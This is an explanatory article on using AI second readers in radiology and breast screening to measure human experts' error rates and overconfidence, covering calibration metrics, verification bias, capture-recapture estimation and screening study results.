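# Can AI deployment expose and measure overconfidence in human experts?

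## What is expert overconfidence, and why does it stay hidden?

Overconfidence is being surer of one's judgements than their accuracy warrants. A radiologist whose reports are correct 75% of the time is overconfident if she feels 90% sure of each one, but not if she feels 75% sure.

Hospitals now use AI to read mammograms, X-rays and tissue slides that a doctor also reads, and sports bodies use tracking systems to judge calls that an official also makes. When the human and the machine disagree, someone can find out who was right, and this reveals mistakes that nobody had counted. But showing overconfidence also requires a record of how sure the expert was, and experts seldom leave one.

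### Error, discrepancy and the reference standard

Suppose two radiologists read the same chest X-ray and only one reports a nodule. The difference between their readings is a discrepancy, regardless of which is right. To call one reading an error, someone has to compare it with a reference standard, which is the evidence treated as the right answer. This can be a biopsy, later follow-up of the patient, or an expert panel's verdict.

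In radiology, a reading is usually judged an error if it departs substantially from the consensus of other radiologists, according to Brady (2016) in *Error and discrepancy in radiology*. Tissue from surgery or autopsy sometimes proves a diagnosis, but he notes that errors are not usually identified this way. He thinks many supposed errors are reasonable differences of opinion.

Peer judgment is an unreliable standard for measuring expert error. Brady cites an experiment in which three experienced radiologists re-read 60 abdominal and pelvic CT scans, half of which they had originally reported themselves. They had major disagreements with their colleagues' readings 26% of the time and with their own earlier readings 32% of the time. The measured error rate also depends on whether reviewers know the outcome. In a 1993 study of women later diagnosed with breast cancer, reviewers who did not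 know the outcome found signs of cancer on 41% of the earlier mammograms, while those who knew it found signs on 75% of the same films.

### What people mean by overconfidence

*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) distinguishes three things that psychologists had been calling overconfidence. Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, as when a pathologist believes she got 95 slides out of 100 right but got 85. Overplacement is ranking yourself too high among your peers. Overprecision is being too certain that you know the truth. Researchers usually test for it by asking people for ranges that they are 90% sure contain the right number, and those ranges contain it less than half the time.

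On hard tasks, people tend to overestimate their own score yet rank themselves below others, and on easy tasks they do the reverse. Moore and Healy explain this without assuming vanity. Suppose a doctor expects to get 80% of a batch of cases right, but the batch is unusually hard and she gets 50%. She senses that it went badly but knows such feelings are unreliable, so she guesses something in between, say 65%. Her reasoning is sensible, yet she has overestimated her score by 15 points. She knows even less about how her colleagues did, so her guess about them stays closer to 80%, and she concludes that she did worse than they did.

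Overestimation on difficult cases is therefore weak evidence that someone is an overconfident type of person. Li (2024) tested people on baseball forecasts, abstract puzzles and guessing strangers' weights, and found that neither overestimation nor overplacement was stable from one task to another. Overprecision might be stable, depending on how the question is asked.

For a yes-or-no diagnosis, the distinction partly disappears. Someone who is too sure that a lesion is benign both overestimates her chance of being right and is too certain of her answer, and no experiment on that single question can separate the two. Most of the medical evidence comes from diagnoses of this kind.

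### Measuring calibration

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of judgements that prove right. Measuring it requires a series of cases, a stated probability for each judgement, and a reference standard to check the judgements against.

Take an expert who says 90% on each of 100 cases and is right on 75. The simplest measure subtracts accuracy from average confidence:

mean confidence − proportion correct = 0.90 − 0.75 = +0.15

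A positive result means overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence. The trouble is that averages cancel. An expert who is far too sure of half her cases and far too doubtful about the rest can score zero. Expected calibration error deals with this by sorting the cases into bands of similar confidence, taking the size of the gap in each band regardless of its direction, and weighting each band by how many cases it holds:

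ECE = Σ (cases in band ÷ all cases) × |proportion correct in band − mean confidence in band|

Our expert used only one band, so the result is again 0.15.

The Brier score, which comes from weather forecasting, works case by case. It sets the outcome at 1 if the judgement was right and 0 if it was wrong, and averages the squared distance between that outcome and the stated probability:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (stated probability − outcome)²

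Each of the 75 right answers adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 to the total, and each of the 25 wrong ones adds (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81. The total is 21, an average of 0.21 per case. A lower average is better, and somebody who answered 50% to everything would average 0.25.

The measures come apart once experts vary their confidence. Here are four who all get 75 cases right out of 100:

| Stated confidence | Confidence minus accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
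|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on every case | +0.15 | 0.15 | 0.210 |
| 75% on every case | 0 | 0 | 0.188 |
| 95% on 50 cases (40 right), 55% on 50 (35 right) | 0 | 0.15 | 0.208 |
| 100% on 50 cases (50 right), 50% on 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |

The expert in the bottom row is the most useful. She is no more accurate than the others, but all her mistakes are among the fifty cases she doubted, so a colleague knows which ones to recheck. Psychologists call this ability discrimination or resolution. The expert who says 75% for every case is perfectly calibrated but lacks this ability.

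A single case cannot show whether an expert is overconfident, because even a perfectly calibrated expert is wrong on one in ten of the cases she feels 90% sure about.

### Why practice rarely corrects the expert

An expert who learned the outcome of every case would presumably notice that she was right less often than she thought, but most experts don't learn every outcome. A radiologist, for example, reports the scan and the patient goes back to another doctor. If the report was wrong, the radiologist may not find out for a year or more, if ever. Brady cites a 1999 study in which 19% of a group of lung cancers had been missed on chest X-rays, and the median delay before diagnosis was 472 days. Sometimes nobody discovers the error. *The Silence Surrounding Diagnostic Errors; Part II*, a health-policy blog post, describes patients who die with the wrong diagnosis, which is then recorded as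 the cause of death because everyone assumes it was correct.

Aiyer, Higham and Yeung argue in *Confidence and Certainty in Medical Diagnoses within Acute Healthcare* that clinicians who get no clear feedback carry on as if it had been good, and become more confident without evidence to support it. The same blog post quotes Mark Graber, a physician who studies diagnostic error, as saying that when he asks an audience of doctors whether they made a diagnostic error in the past year, typically about 1% say yes. Although this is an anecdote and doctors have reasons not to admit errors in public, the figure is very low.

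The most common kind of radiological error also gives radiologists no cue to doubt their reading. Brady reports that 60–80% of errors are perceptual, meaning the radiologist never noticed an abnormality that is visible in retrospect. A radiologist who notices a shadow but misjudges it may at least remember hesitating.

A second reading would catch some of these errors. Lysen (2023), in *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, a history of the subject, describes research from 1950 showing that an independent second reading of chest films reduced errors. Five years later, two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that Britain was still neglecting the idea. Lysen thinks the extra workload discouraged people, as did the awkward question of who besides a radiologist might do the reading. She also notes that doctors already discussed doubtful films together, but those discussions could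 help only with films that somebody doubted.

Occasional review by colleagues covers too few cases to show whether an expert is overconfident. If a colleague checks eight of an expert's cases and finds six correct, the expert may still be right 90% of the time, because an expert that accurate would get six or fewer right in nearly one in five such reviews. The same expert would get 75 or fewer right out of 100 less than once in ten thousand reviews, but few departments have that many checked cases for each doctor. Waite, Grigorian and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Perceptual Expertise in Radiology*, observe that the profession usually infers expertise from title, training and years of service instead of measuring it.

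### How often experts were wrong before AI checking

Radiologists knew about their errors earlier than most experts, because an X-ray stays on file and anyone can read it again. They found out by accident, when the US Veterans Administration tried to determine after the Second World War which type of chest film was best for finding tuberculosis. According to Lysen, the results published in 1947 showed that no type stood out and that the five readers disagreed with one another to a degree that shocked the field. The radiologist Henry Garland confirmed the disagreement in 1949. Together, the reports showed that readers differed from each other in about 30% of cases and from their own earlier readings in about 20%. Many radiologists did not believe it, and one researcher remarked that only people who had re-read a series of films themselves could appreciate "the hard fact of their own unreliability".

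Waite and colleagues cite Garland's figure as a miss rate. They give it as a 33% error rate on films that contained an abnormality, measured against a group of experts, and say it has not improved in seven decades. Lysen and Shore (2007), in *Why Has Evidence of Error-Filled Diagnostic Medicine Not Led to Changes*, describe the 30% as disagreement between readers. By the definitions above, that is a discrepancy rate, which does not measure how often the patient had the disease.

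Brady puts the day-to-day error rate in radiology at 3–5% and the average in retrospective studies at 30%, taking both figures from the radiologist Leonard Berlin. The two are compatible because the first is a share of all films read and the second is a share of abnormal films only. Suppose 100 of 1,000 films are abnormal, and a radiologist misses 30 of those and raises a false alarm on 10 normal ones. She has missed 30% of the abnormal films but made errors on 4% of all the films. Shore, reviewing Berlin's work, reports that the average error rate falls from 30% to 3.5–4% when the test set mixes normal and abnormal films as an ordinary day's work does.

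Both are fair descriptions. A patient with a tumour has reason to care about the 30%, while a hospital manager will probably quote the 4%. The choice matters a good deal for judging overconfidence, because a radiologist who feels 96% sure of her reports in general may be well calibrated over the whole day's work but badly overconfident about the films that show an abnormality. An error rate based only on cases somebody had reason to flag is distorted further.

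### How sure they were

Researchers have studied physicians' mistakes much more than their confidence. In 2013 Meyer and colleagues gave 118 American general internists four written cases, two easier and two harder. The information came in stages, from the patient's history to definitive tests, and at each stage the doctors listed their diagnoses and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. They got 55.3% of the easier cases right and only 5.8% of the harder ones, but their average confidence was nearly as high on the harder cases (6.4) as on the easier ones (7.2). The more confident doctors asked for fewer additional tests. In an interview for *Bold and Wrong*, a piece from the risk management foundation of Harvard's medical institutions, Meyer doubted that physicians had ever been taught to assess themselves in this way.

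A 0–10 confidence rating is not a probability, so 6.4 out of 10 cannot be read as 64% and does not show 58 points of overconfidence. A doctor who circles 6 may mean only "this is my best guess and I am fairly comfortable with it". But the ratings are still a poor sign, because confidence hardly changed when accuracy fell by almost 50 points. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students*, published in December 2025, found the same pattern. The dentists and students had an accuracy of 70% on one case and 35% on another, while their average confidence was 7.2 and 6.3.

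*You think the diagnosis is correct, but are you right* (Today's Hospitalist, 2005) describes an earlier experiment with partly different results. Friedman and colleagues gave medical students, residents and faculty internists deliberately hard cases, often without the decisive test result. Experience improved accuracy, with faculty getting 50% of diagnoses right and residents 44%, but it did not help doctors know when they were right. Confidence matched correctness in 64% of cases for faculty and 63% for residents. The students did best on this measure, at 78%, because they knew the cases were too hard for them.

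When faculty confidence and correctness did not match, the doctors were more often underconfident than overconfident. Based on the published percentages, faculty were confident in roughly a quarter of their wrong diagnoses and doubted nearly half of their right ones. But the researchers inferred confidence from how likely the doctors were to seek further help, which probably exaggerates the underconfidence, because a careful doctor may look something up while feeling fairly sure. It is harder to explain the confident wrong diagnoses this way.

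A more recent experiment avoids several of these problems. In *Physicians’ metacognition in medical decision-making*, Lakhlifi, Kouzy and colleagues (2025) asked 52 French physicians to judge whether each of 60 written headache cases was urgent. The physicians rated their confidence from 50% (pure guesswork) to 100% (certainty), so it could be compared directly with their accuracy. They were right 78.6% of the time but 87.5% confident on average, and 46 of the 52 were overconfident. Seniority made no detectable difference. Their confidence was only a weak guide to whether they were right, as it was typically about 4 points higher for correct judgments than for wrong ones. When they wrongly judged that an urgent case could wait, their confidence still averaged 84%.

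At the end, the same doctors estimated how many cases they had got right overall, and guessed about 10 points too low on average. So they were overconfident about individual cases but not about their overall record. The overconfidence about individual cases is more worrying, because doctors decide whether to seek a second opinion case by case.

Aiyer and colleagues reviewed 77 studies of diagnostic confidence, found in a search in early 2024. Only 33 had analysed calibration. In those, confidence was often too high or too low relative to accuracy, and overconfidence was most typical of complex cases. Experience did not reliably correct this, though feedback during training did help. One reason seems to be that confidence rises with the amount of information a doctor has gathered, while accuracy depends more on its quality. *Metacognition and diagnostic decision-making*, published in March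 2026, describes the classic demonstration by the psychologist Stuart Oskamp. He gave clinicians one patient's file in stages, and their confidence rose at each stage while their accuracy improved only modestly.

Most of the studies in the review used written vignettes, which differ from real cases in ways that could affect confidence. Researchers choose the cases, often because they are tricky, and Moore and Healy showed that difficulty alone is almost enough to produce overestimation. Nobody is harmed by a wrong answer, and participants have no colleague to ask. Aiyer and colleagues mention a study in which nurses were both less accurate and less confident in a realistic simulation than on paper, so vignettes could either overstate or understate overconfidence. Studies of real patients usually record confidence without a reference standard to compare it with. The evidence is thinnest for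 the experts whose work AI tools now re-read, as only four of the 77 studies dealt with radiology and four with pathology.

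## How does a disagreement with an AI become a measured error rate?

Checking by AI can provide a large number of real cases with two readings each, which the vignette studies lack. But a disagreement with an AI doesn't by itself show that the expert was wrong. To measure an error rate, software has to compare the expert's recorded opinion with the AI's reading and flag the differences, adjudicators have to decide who was right, and somebody has to count the errors they confirm. Some cases drop out during this process, and both the software and the adjudicators make mistakes.

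### From an opinion to a confirmed error

*Evaluation of AI-based detection of incidental pulmonary emboli in cardiac CT angiography* (Brin, Gilat and colleagues, 2025) applied these steps to 1,534 heart scans from an Israeli hospital. Radiologists had written their reports without AI. The researchers then ran a commercial program that detects pulmonary emboli, blood clots in the arteries of the lungs that sometimes appear on heart scans by chance. It flagged 27 scans. A second program searched the radiologists' reports and found a clot mentioned in ten, all among the 27, which left 17 discrepancies.

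A radiologist with 20 years' experience and a resident reviewed those 17 scans together, without knowing what the report or the AI had concluded. They saw a clot in 12 and none in five. Two of the 12 reports did mention the clot, but the report-reading software had overlooked it. So the 17 discrepancies were ten misses by radiologists, five false alarms by the AI and two mistakes by the report-reading software.

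The radiologists had therefore missed 10 of the 22 known clots, or 45%. With so few clots, the true rate could easily be 25% or 65%. The radiologists were also examining hearts. Seven of the 10 missed clots were in the smallest branches of the arteries, where doctors disagree about how much a clot matters.

Extracting findings from reports is difficult because a keyword search for "effusion" will also match "no evidence of consolidation, pneumothorax, or pleural effusion", which means there is none. Cheng, Wen and Lu (2026), in *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports*, trained a small language model to compare reports with an image classifier's scores for nine findings. The model correctly judged whether the report and scores agreed in 98.5% of test pairs, compared with 80.5% for a set of keyword rules. A correct flag shows only that the report and scores disagree, and either the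 radiologist or the classifier may be wrong.

The software also needs a rule for uncertain wording such as "possible effusion". Cheng and colleagues counted such wording as a mismatch whenever the classifier's score was high, and they describe this as a convention of the test, not a clinical rule. Reducing every report to yes or no discards what may be the only record of the radiologist's doubt. A radiologist who wrote "probably no clot" and was wrong made an error but was not necessarily overconfident.

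### Four ways to arrange the check

An error rate describes the expert only if the opinion was her own. This depends on when she saw the AI's output.

| Arrangement | When the expert sees the AI's output | Does an opinion formed without AI survive? |
|---|---|---|
| AI shown before the opinion | While reading the case | No, unless she records a provisional opinion first |
| AI as second reader | After recording her reading, if at all | Yes, if the output stays hidden until then |
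| AI as extra reader | After the normal human reading is complete | Yes, though it may be the joint opinion of several readers |
| Retrospective audit | Long afterwards or never | Yes, if she had no AI at the time |

When the AI's output is on the screen from the start, the final report reflects both the expert's judgment and the AI's. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists mammogram ratings that supposedly came from an AI. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of the mammograms correctly when the suggested rating was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers had made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust, so the effect in a hospital may be smaller. But the software has no disagreement to flag when an expert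 adopts the AI's mistake, or when the AI's output leads her to correct her own.

A simple remedy is to make the expert answer first. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists, who looked for 33 possible findings in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output immediately, and eight saw it only after giving a provisional diagnosis. When the AI flagged a finding, the first group reported it 71% of the time and the second group 65%, a modest difference for such a small experiment. The second group revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's output. Recording the provisional diagnosis did not noticeably lengthen the work.

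Breast screening programmes in many countries already require two readings of each mammogram, and an AI can provide one of them. The human reading is independent only if the radiologist learns nothing about the AI's assessment before finishing it. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* reports that in a German screening programme, the worklist showed which examinations the AI considered normal before anyone opened them. Some radiologists read those examinations in the AI-supported viewer and then switched to other software for the rest. The researchers were counting readings in the other software as readings without AI, so they had to change their analysis plan.

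Using AI as an extra reader avoids this problem because the humans have already finished their reading, as in GEMINI, a study of breast screening in Scotland. The extra reader is usually there to catch missed disease, so the AI flags cases that the humans called normal, and this doesn't count the humans' false alarms.

*Cross-Check QA* (2023) describes a narrower safety check at an American health system. Radiologists had AI output available for 111,674 urgent CT scans, and software raised an alert only if the radiologist's report was negative, the AI's result was strongly positive and the radiologist had not opened that result. The software flagged 46 scans, and reviewers confirmed a missed diagnosis in 26. Those 26 are 0.02% of all the scans, but that figure isn't the radiologists' miss rate, because the workflow didn't count abnormalities that a radiologist noticed with the AI's help or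 correct AI results that a radiologist opened and dismissed.

Retrospective audits capture the expert opinions least influenced by AI, because the expert wrote her report without AI and didn't know that one would check it. But these audits come too late to help many of the patients, and they can usually measure error but not overconfidence, because old reports seldom record how confident the expert was.

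### What the audit log must hold

A log can support a claim about overconfidence only if it records the expert's confidence before the AI's output can change it. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély, 2026), participants gave a diagnosis and a confidence rating for each X-ray before seeing the AI's diagnosis, its confidence and a heat map of the regions behind it. They then gave a final diagnosis and a new confidence rating. The ratings ran from one to seven, but a hospital measuring calibration would need to ask for a probability, as Fogliato and colleagues did with a slider from 0% to 100%.

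Hospital logs often record an expert's actions in detail but omit her first opinion. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) examines an AI that looks for lung clots at a large American health system, using records of 117,063 scans from before and after its introduction. The vendor's data showed when a radiologist opened a scan, whether she looked at the AI's alert, and when she started and signed the report. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI reported in the first year, but only 12% by the second. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have stopped checking. If the log had included a first opinion for each scan, and someone had established whether the scan showed a clot, the researchers could have counted how often radiologists gave up a correct reading.

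The log should also record the software version and the threshold at which the software flags a case, since an update can change the number of discrepancies even when the radiologists' performance stays the same. It should record what the adjudicators saw before they decided. It also has to include the cases on which everyone agreed, because they are needed for the denominator of an error rate.

### Errors that nobody flags

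If the expert and the AI both miss a tumour, they agree, and nobody reviews the case. The number of confirmed errors is therefore a lower bound on the number of real errors, provided the adjudicators were right about the ones they confirmed.

In *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms*, Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues (2026) reviewed only 385 of 3,902 emergency head scans. The scans came from a Stockholm hospital where two radiologists read every scan in turn, and the researchers ran three AI programs on them to look for bleeding. Both radiologists and all three programs called 3,517 scans negative, and the researchers accepted this without looking again. Among the rest, they confirmed 176 bleeds. The first radiologist, usually a resident, had missed 24 of them (13.6%) and the second eight (4.5%).

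If ten more bleeds were hidden among the 3,517 agreed negatives (fewer than one in 300), the first radiologist would have missed 34 of 186 bleeds (18.3%). The second would have missed 18 of 186 (9.7%), more than double that radiologist's measured rate. Even a tiny error rate among agreed negatives can change the miss rates this much because agreed negatives far outnumber known bleeds.

Verification bias arises when researchers check only some cases, usually the flagged ones, against the reference standard. Sometimes they check only a few of the flagged cases. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* describes an AI that marked suspected fractures missing from the radiologists' reports. The researchers adjudicated only 11 of these cases, chosen partly because the patients had also had a CT scan. Doctors presumably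 order CT for the more worrying injuries, so we can't infer from these 11 how often the AI was right about the others. Bail decisions have a similar gap, because a judge never learns how a defendant she detained would have behaved if released.

### Estimating what both missed

Ecologists have a way to count animals they haven't seen. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, and later check how many fish in a second catch carry a mark. The method is called capture–recapture, and it can be applied to two readers of the same scans. Suppose a radiologist finds 90 cancers, an AI finds 80, and 72 of these are the same cancers:

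| | AI found | AI missed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist found | 72 | 18 | 90 |
| Radiologist missed | 8 | ? | ? |
| Total | 80 | ? | ? |

Together they found 98. The AI found 72 of the radiologist's 90 cancers, which is 80%. If it also finds 80% of the cancers she misses, then its 80 finds must be 80% of all the cancers, so there are 100:

estimated total = found by radiologist × found by AI ÷ found by both = 90 × 80 ÷ 72 = 100

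On this estimate, two cancers escaped both of them, and the radiologist missed ten instead of the eight that checking confirmed.

The weak point is the assumption that the AI does equally well on the cancers the radiologist finds and the ones the radiologist misses. Suppose the example also included 20 cancers too faint for either of them to see. There would then be 120 cancers, 22 of them missed by both readers, and the radiologist's miss rate would be 25% instead of 10%. But the radiologist would still find 90, the AI would still find 80 and the overlap would still be 72, so the formula would still give 100 and no one could detect the error from the data.

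The Stockholm scans show the same failure in real data. The first radiologist found 152 bleeds and the best AI found 159, with 142 in common. The formula gives a total of 170, which would mean that they both missed only one bleed. They both missed at least seven, since the other readers brought the known total to 176. The estimate is worse for the two radiologists. The second found every bleed that the first had found, so the formula implies that together they missed none, but the AI programs found eight more.

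Shared misses can also outnumber the ones that a disagreement would reveal. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports an experiment with an unusually large share of known cancers, in which human second readers failed to report 45 cancers. The first reader had also missed 32 of them. A review of only the disagreements would have found the other 13, which the AI had marked and the human readers had dismissed.

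Böhning and Patilea (2008), in *A capture–recapture approach for screening using two diagnostic tests*, show that data from screening studies often contradict this assumption. They propose estimators that let the two tests be related, as long as the relationship takes the same form in people with and without the disease. These estimators did better than the simple formula in studies where researchers had established everyone's true status. A clinic that has only flagged cases cannot check the new assumption either.

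Checking a random sample of the cases that nobody flagged is more reliable. *TensorBound* (2026), a study of faults in AI software, shows how the arithmetic works. Its screening had excluded 6,729 records as irrelevant. Two people independently reviewed 600 of these and found four relevant ones, so an estimated 4 × 6,729 ÷ 600, or about 45, records were wrongly excluded. The 95% interval runs from 14 to 111 because an estimate based on four cases is imprecise. The Stockholm hospital would face the same difficulty. If it re-read 600 of its 3,517 agreed negatives and found no bleeding, there could still be about 16 bleeds among the rest, which is a lot compared with the first radiologist's 24 known misses.

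Another method is to plant errors and see how many the checker catches. *To Err Is Human* (2025) did this with an AI that looks for mistakes in published AI research. The AI flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 papers, and human reviewers confirmed 263. But it found only 60% of 90 mistakes that the researchers had planted. If it is equally good at finding natural mistakes, the 60 papers contain about 263 ÷ 0.6 = 438. This estimate is rough because planted mistakes may be easier or harder to spot than natural ones. In medicine, a cancer that both readers missed will often become apparent later, and screening programmes record interval cancers, which are diagnosed before a woman's next screen.

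### The adjudicators' own errors

The account so far assumes that adjudicators get the flagged cases right, and hindsight is the first of several reasons they might not. In *AI for interpreting screening mammograms*, two breast radiologists re-examined earlier mammograms of 729 women who had since been diagnosed with cancer, and decided which cancers the original readers had missed, with the later images beside them. As Brady's example showed, knowing the outcome can greatly inflate the count of misses.

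Adjudicators may also be overconfident. Lehner and Yeo (2025), in *When is using AI the rational choice?*, warn that experts looking back at a mistake may wrongly believe they would have avoided it. They add that a missed diagnosis routinely prompts a review, while a correct one rarely does. Reviewed cases therefore overrepresent the expert's failures.

An AI's marking can also bias the review, because it shows the adjudicator where to look and what to expect. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts moved on average about halfway from their own first estimate towards an AI's, and time pressure strengthened the effect. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, false AI marks cut the share of normal scans that inexperienced readers rated unremarkable from 63% to 23%, while the share for very experienced readers didn't change.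 Both studies tested people making diagnoses, but an adjudicator looking at a marked scan is in much the same position.

The obvious safeguard is to hide the marking at first. In *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software*, which covers a British company that reads scans remotely, auditors examined each scan before seeing the original report and the AI's image. Brin and colleagues hid both readings. A reviewer who knows that every case is a disagreement can still guess that either the human or the AI reported a finding. Mixing in cases on which the two agreed would make this harder to guess and would also provide the random sample of agreed negatives.

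Loyalty to a colleague can bias a reviewer in the opposite direction. Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy (2026), in *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT*, found at least one difference between the AI's output and the radiologist's report in 546 of 650 chest scans. A senior radiologist at the same hospital compared both versions and sided with the report in all but two of the 546. The paper concludes that the AI performed poorly. That may be true, since the reporting radiologists had already seen its output and presumably rejected what looked wrong. But a reviewer who knows which answer is his colleague's has a reason to prefer it, so this design cannot separate the AI's mistakes from the reviewer's loyalty. The British auditors never reviewed their own reports, which removes the most direct conflict of interest, though each case had only one auditor.

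### When the reference standard is also an opinion

Even a fair adjudicator needs a reference standard, and often the only one available is more expert opinion. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) analyses 227 radiologists who gave probabilities for findings on chest X-rays, the kind of data needed to measure calibration. Its reference standard is the average probability given by five other radiologists, so an expert who sees something those five overlooked gets a worse score. Fogliato and colleagues used a majority vote among radiologists. Agreement among those radiologists was weak, partly because the researchers had deliberately chosen difficult X-rays.

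Baltay and colleagues scored the same decisions twice to test how much the choice of standard matters. They had 51 Hungarian high-school students with no medical training look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays. Each student did the task once with an AI and once without, in random order and at least 28 days apart. The AI was deliberately mediocre, agreeing with the public database's labels on 35 of the 50 images. Measured against those labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the AI to 65.3% with it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

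The researchers then asked a radiologist and two radiology residents to grade the images without seeing the labels or the AI's answers. This panel judged 23 of the 50 knees to be indeterminate. On the remaining 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, which was not statistically significant in the main analysis. Most of the apparent benefit had come from the 23 indeterminate knees, where the AI's answers had moved students towards the database's label. Counting all 23 as healthy, or all as diseased, still showed no significant benefit.

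The choice of standard also changed which answers counted as errors. The panel found arthritis in five knees that the database listed as healthy, and the AI had called three of these diseased. The students agreed with the AI about those three knees 101 times. All 101 answers were correct by the panel's labels, but by the database's labels they were cases of automation bias, meaning that the student had accepted a wrong answer from a machine.

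This doesn't show that the panel was right and the database wrong, because the three panel members barely agreed with one another on the full five-grade scale (0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The experiment also provides little evidence about how much an AI helps radiologists, since the readers were students and there were only 27 clear images. But it is good evidence that a respectable-looking reference standard can create or remove a result. An audit of experts could take the same precaution by calculating the error rate without the indeterminate cases, then with them counted one way, then the other. If a radiologist felt 90% sure of her reports and her error rate was 5% on one count and 20% on another, she would look underconfident by the first figure and overconfident by the second.

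## What has AI checking found in breast screening?

In many breast screening programmes, two people read every case, and the programme eventually learns what happened to most of the women whom nobody flagged. In three studies that added an AI to the two human readers, routine reading had missed 7–9% of the cancers known by the end. A miss counts as an error only if a reader could have seen the cancer at the time.

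### Double reading and what happens afterwards

The British screening programme invites women aged 50 to 71 for a mammogram every three years. In double reading, two readers, who may be radiologists or specially trained radiographers, each decide whether to recall the woman for further tests. If they disagree, further readers decide, a step known as arbitration. Some centres arbitrate only disagreements, while others arbitrate every proposed recall (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*).

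Most missed cancers are found later, some as interval cancers, which are diagnosed before the next screen is due. *Breast screening*, the official guidance for the English programme, reports that for every 1,000 women screened, about nine have a cancer found at screening and about three have an interval cancer. Women without symptoms have another mammogram three years later, which finds many of the remaining cancers. So a researcher who waits can learn the outcome even for women whom both readers and the AI considered normal. The researchers who studied the Stockholm head scans could not do this.

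But follow-up only shows who developed cancer. A tumour diagnosed in 2019 may have been invisible on a 2016 mammogram, or may not have existed yet. Someone has to look at the old mammogram again before calling the original reading an error.

### Adding an AI to two human readers

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) reports the GEMINI study, which added a commercial AI to routine screening in the Aberdeen area for about seven months of 2023. Two people read each mammogram and a third settled any disagreement, all without seeing the AI's output. If they decided against recall but the AI had flagged the case for recall, two or three senior readers looked again, with the areas the AI had marked as suspicious outlined on the image.

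Routine reading found 106 cancers among 10,889 women. The AI flagged another 1,345 women whom the readers had not recalled. The senior readers recalled 55 of them, and 11 had cancer. Routine reading had therefore missed 11 of the 117 known cancers:

11 ÷ (106 + 11) = 9.4%

With so few cancers, the true share could be anywhere from about 5% to 16%.

Four of the 11 cases had already been through arbitration, which this centre used only when the two original readers disagreed. In each, one reader had wanted to recall the woman, though perhaps because of a different spot, and a third reader had decided against it. Both original readers had passed the other seven.

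The 9.4% is a lower bound on the share of cancers that routine reading failed to find, because three years of follow-up for interval cancers are not yet available. At the English rate, a group this size would have about 33 interval cancers, though the extra check may have caught some of these early. If 25 interval cancers appear, routine reading would have failed to find 36 of 142 cancers, or 25%.

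But it is not a lower bound on errors. The researchers told the senior readers to recall women with subtle changes as well as plainly suspicious ones, so some of the 11 may be cancers that many competent readers would have passed. The original readers also knew about the study, which may have made them more careful than usual.

Two larger studies used nearly the same arrangement. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (Lehnen, Polenske and colleagues, 2026) followed 15,356 women at six German sites. ScreenTrustCAD screened 55,581 women in Sweden, and *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a review by Sossavi, Roy and Molière (2026), reports its results. The Swedish counts below are calculated from the published rates.

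| Study | Cancers found by two human readers | Further cancers found after an AI flag | Share of known cancers the humans missed | Extra false alarms per extra cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMINI (Scotland) | 106 | 11 | 9.4% | 4 |
| Lehnen and colleagues (Germany) | 105 | 10 | 8.7% | 14 |
| ScreenTrustCAD (Sweden) | 250 | 19 | 7.1% | roughly 4 |

The results agree across three countries and three AI products, which is reassuring, but they don't show that the AI reads better than a person. A third human reader might also have found extra cancers, and GEMINI had no comparison group with one. When an AI replaces some of the human reading instead of adding to it, the advantage largely disappears. Sossavi and colleagues pooled 13 studies covering 1.03 million screens. Most of the studies simulated this substitution, and the pooled results showed almost no difference in cancer detection (a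 ratio of 1.01, with a 95% interval of 0.96 to 1.07).

### False alarms and the AI's own misses

In GEMINI, finding the 11 extra cancers meant recalling 44 women who were found not to have cancer. That is four false alarms per cancer, close to the centre's usual three to four. The AI alone would have produced far more false alarms per cancer, since fewer than one in 100 of its extra flags led to a diagnosis. The senior readers dismissed most of the others quickly, often because an earlier mammogram, which the AI did not use, showed the same feature unchanged. Some of the dismissed flags may still turn out to be cancers.

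The extra cancers came with more false alarms in Germany, where the number of women recalled rose from 689 to 838 and only ten of the additional 149 had cancer. The German AI also failed to flag 13 of the 115 known cancers, all of which a human reader had caught. It still did better than the average reader working alone, who would have missed 27, but slightly worse than the two readers together, who missed ten. These comparisons leave out interval cancers, which would add to the misses of both the AI and the readers.

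De Vries and colleagues could also estimate some of the human readers' false alarms, because the AI had assessed every mammogram. They simulated a rule under which the AI replaced the second reader whenever the AI and the first reader both found that a woman did not need to be recalled. The rule would have cut recalls by 12.2% and still caught all 106 cancers. About 60 women had therefore been recalled for tests because of the second reader alone, and none of them turned out to have cancer.

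Results from Denmark support the same conclusion. After the Danish programme introduced AI, false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63% of screens and cancer detection rose, according to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in the programme could have contributed.

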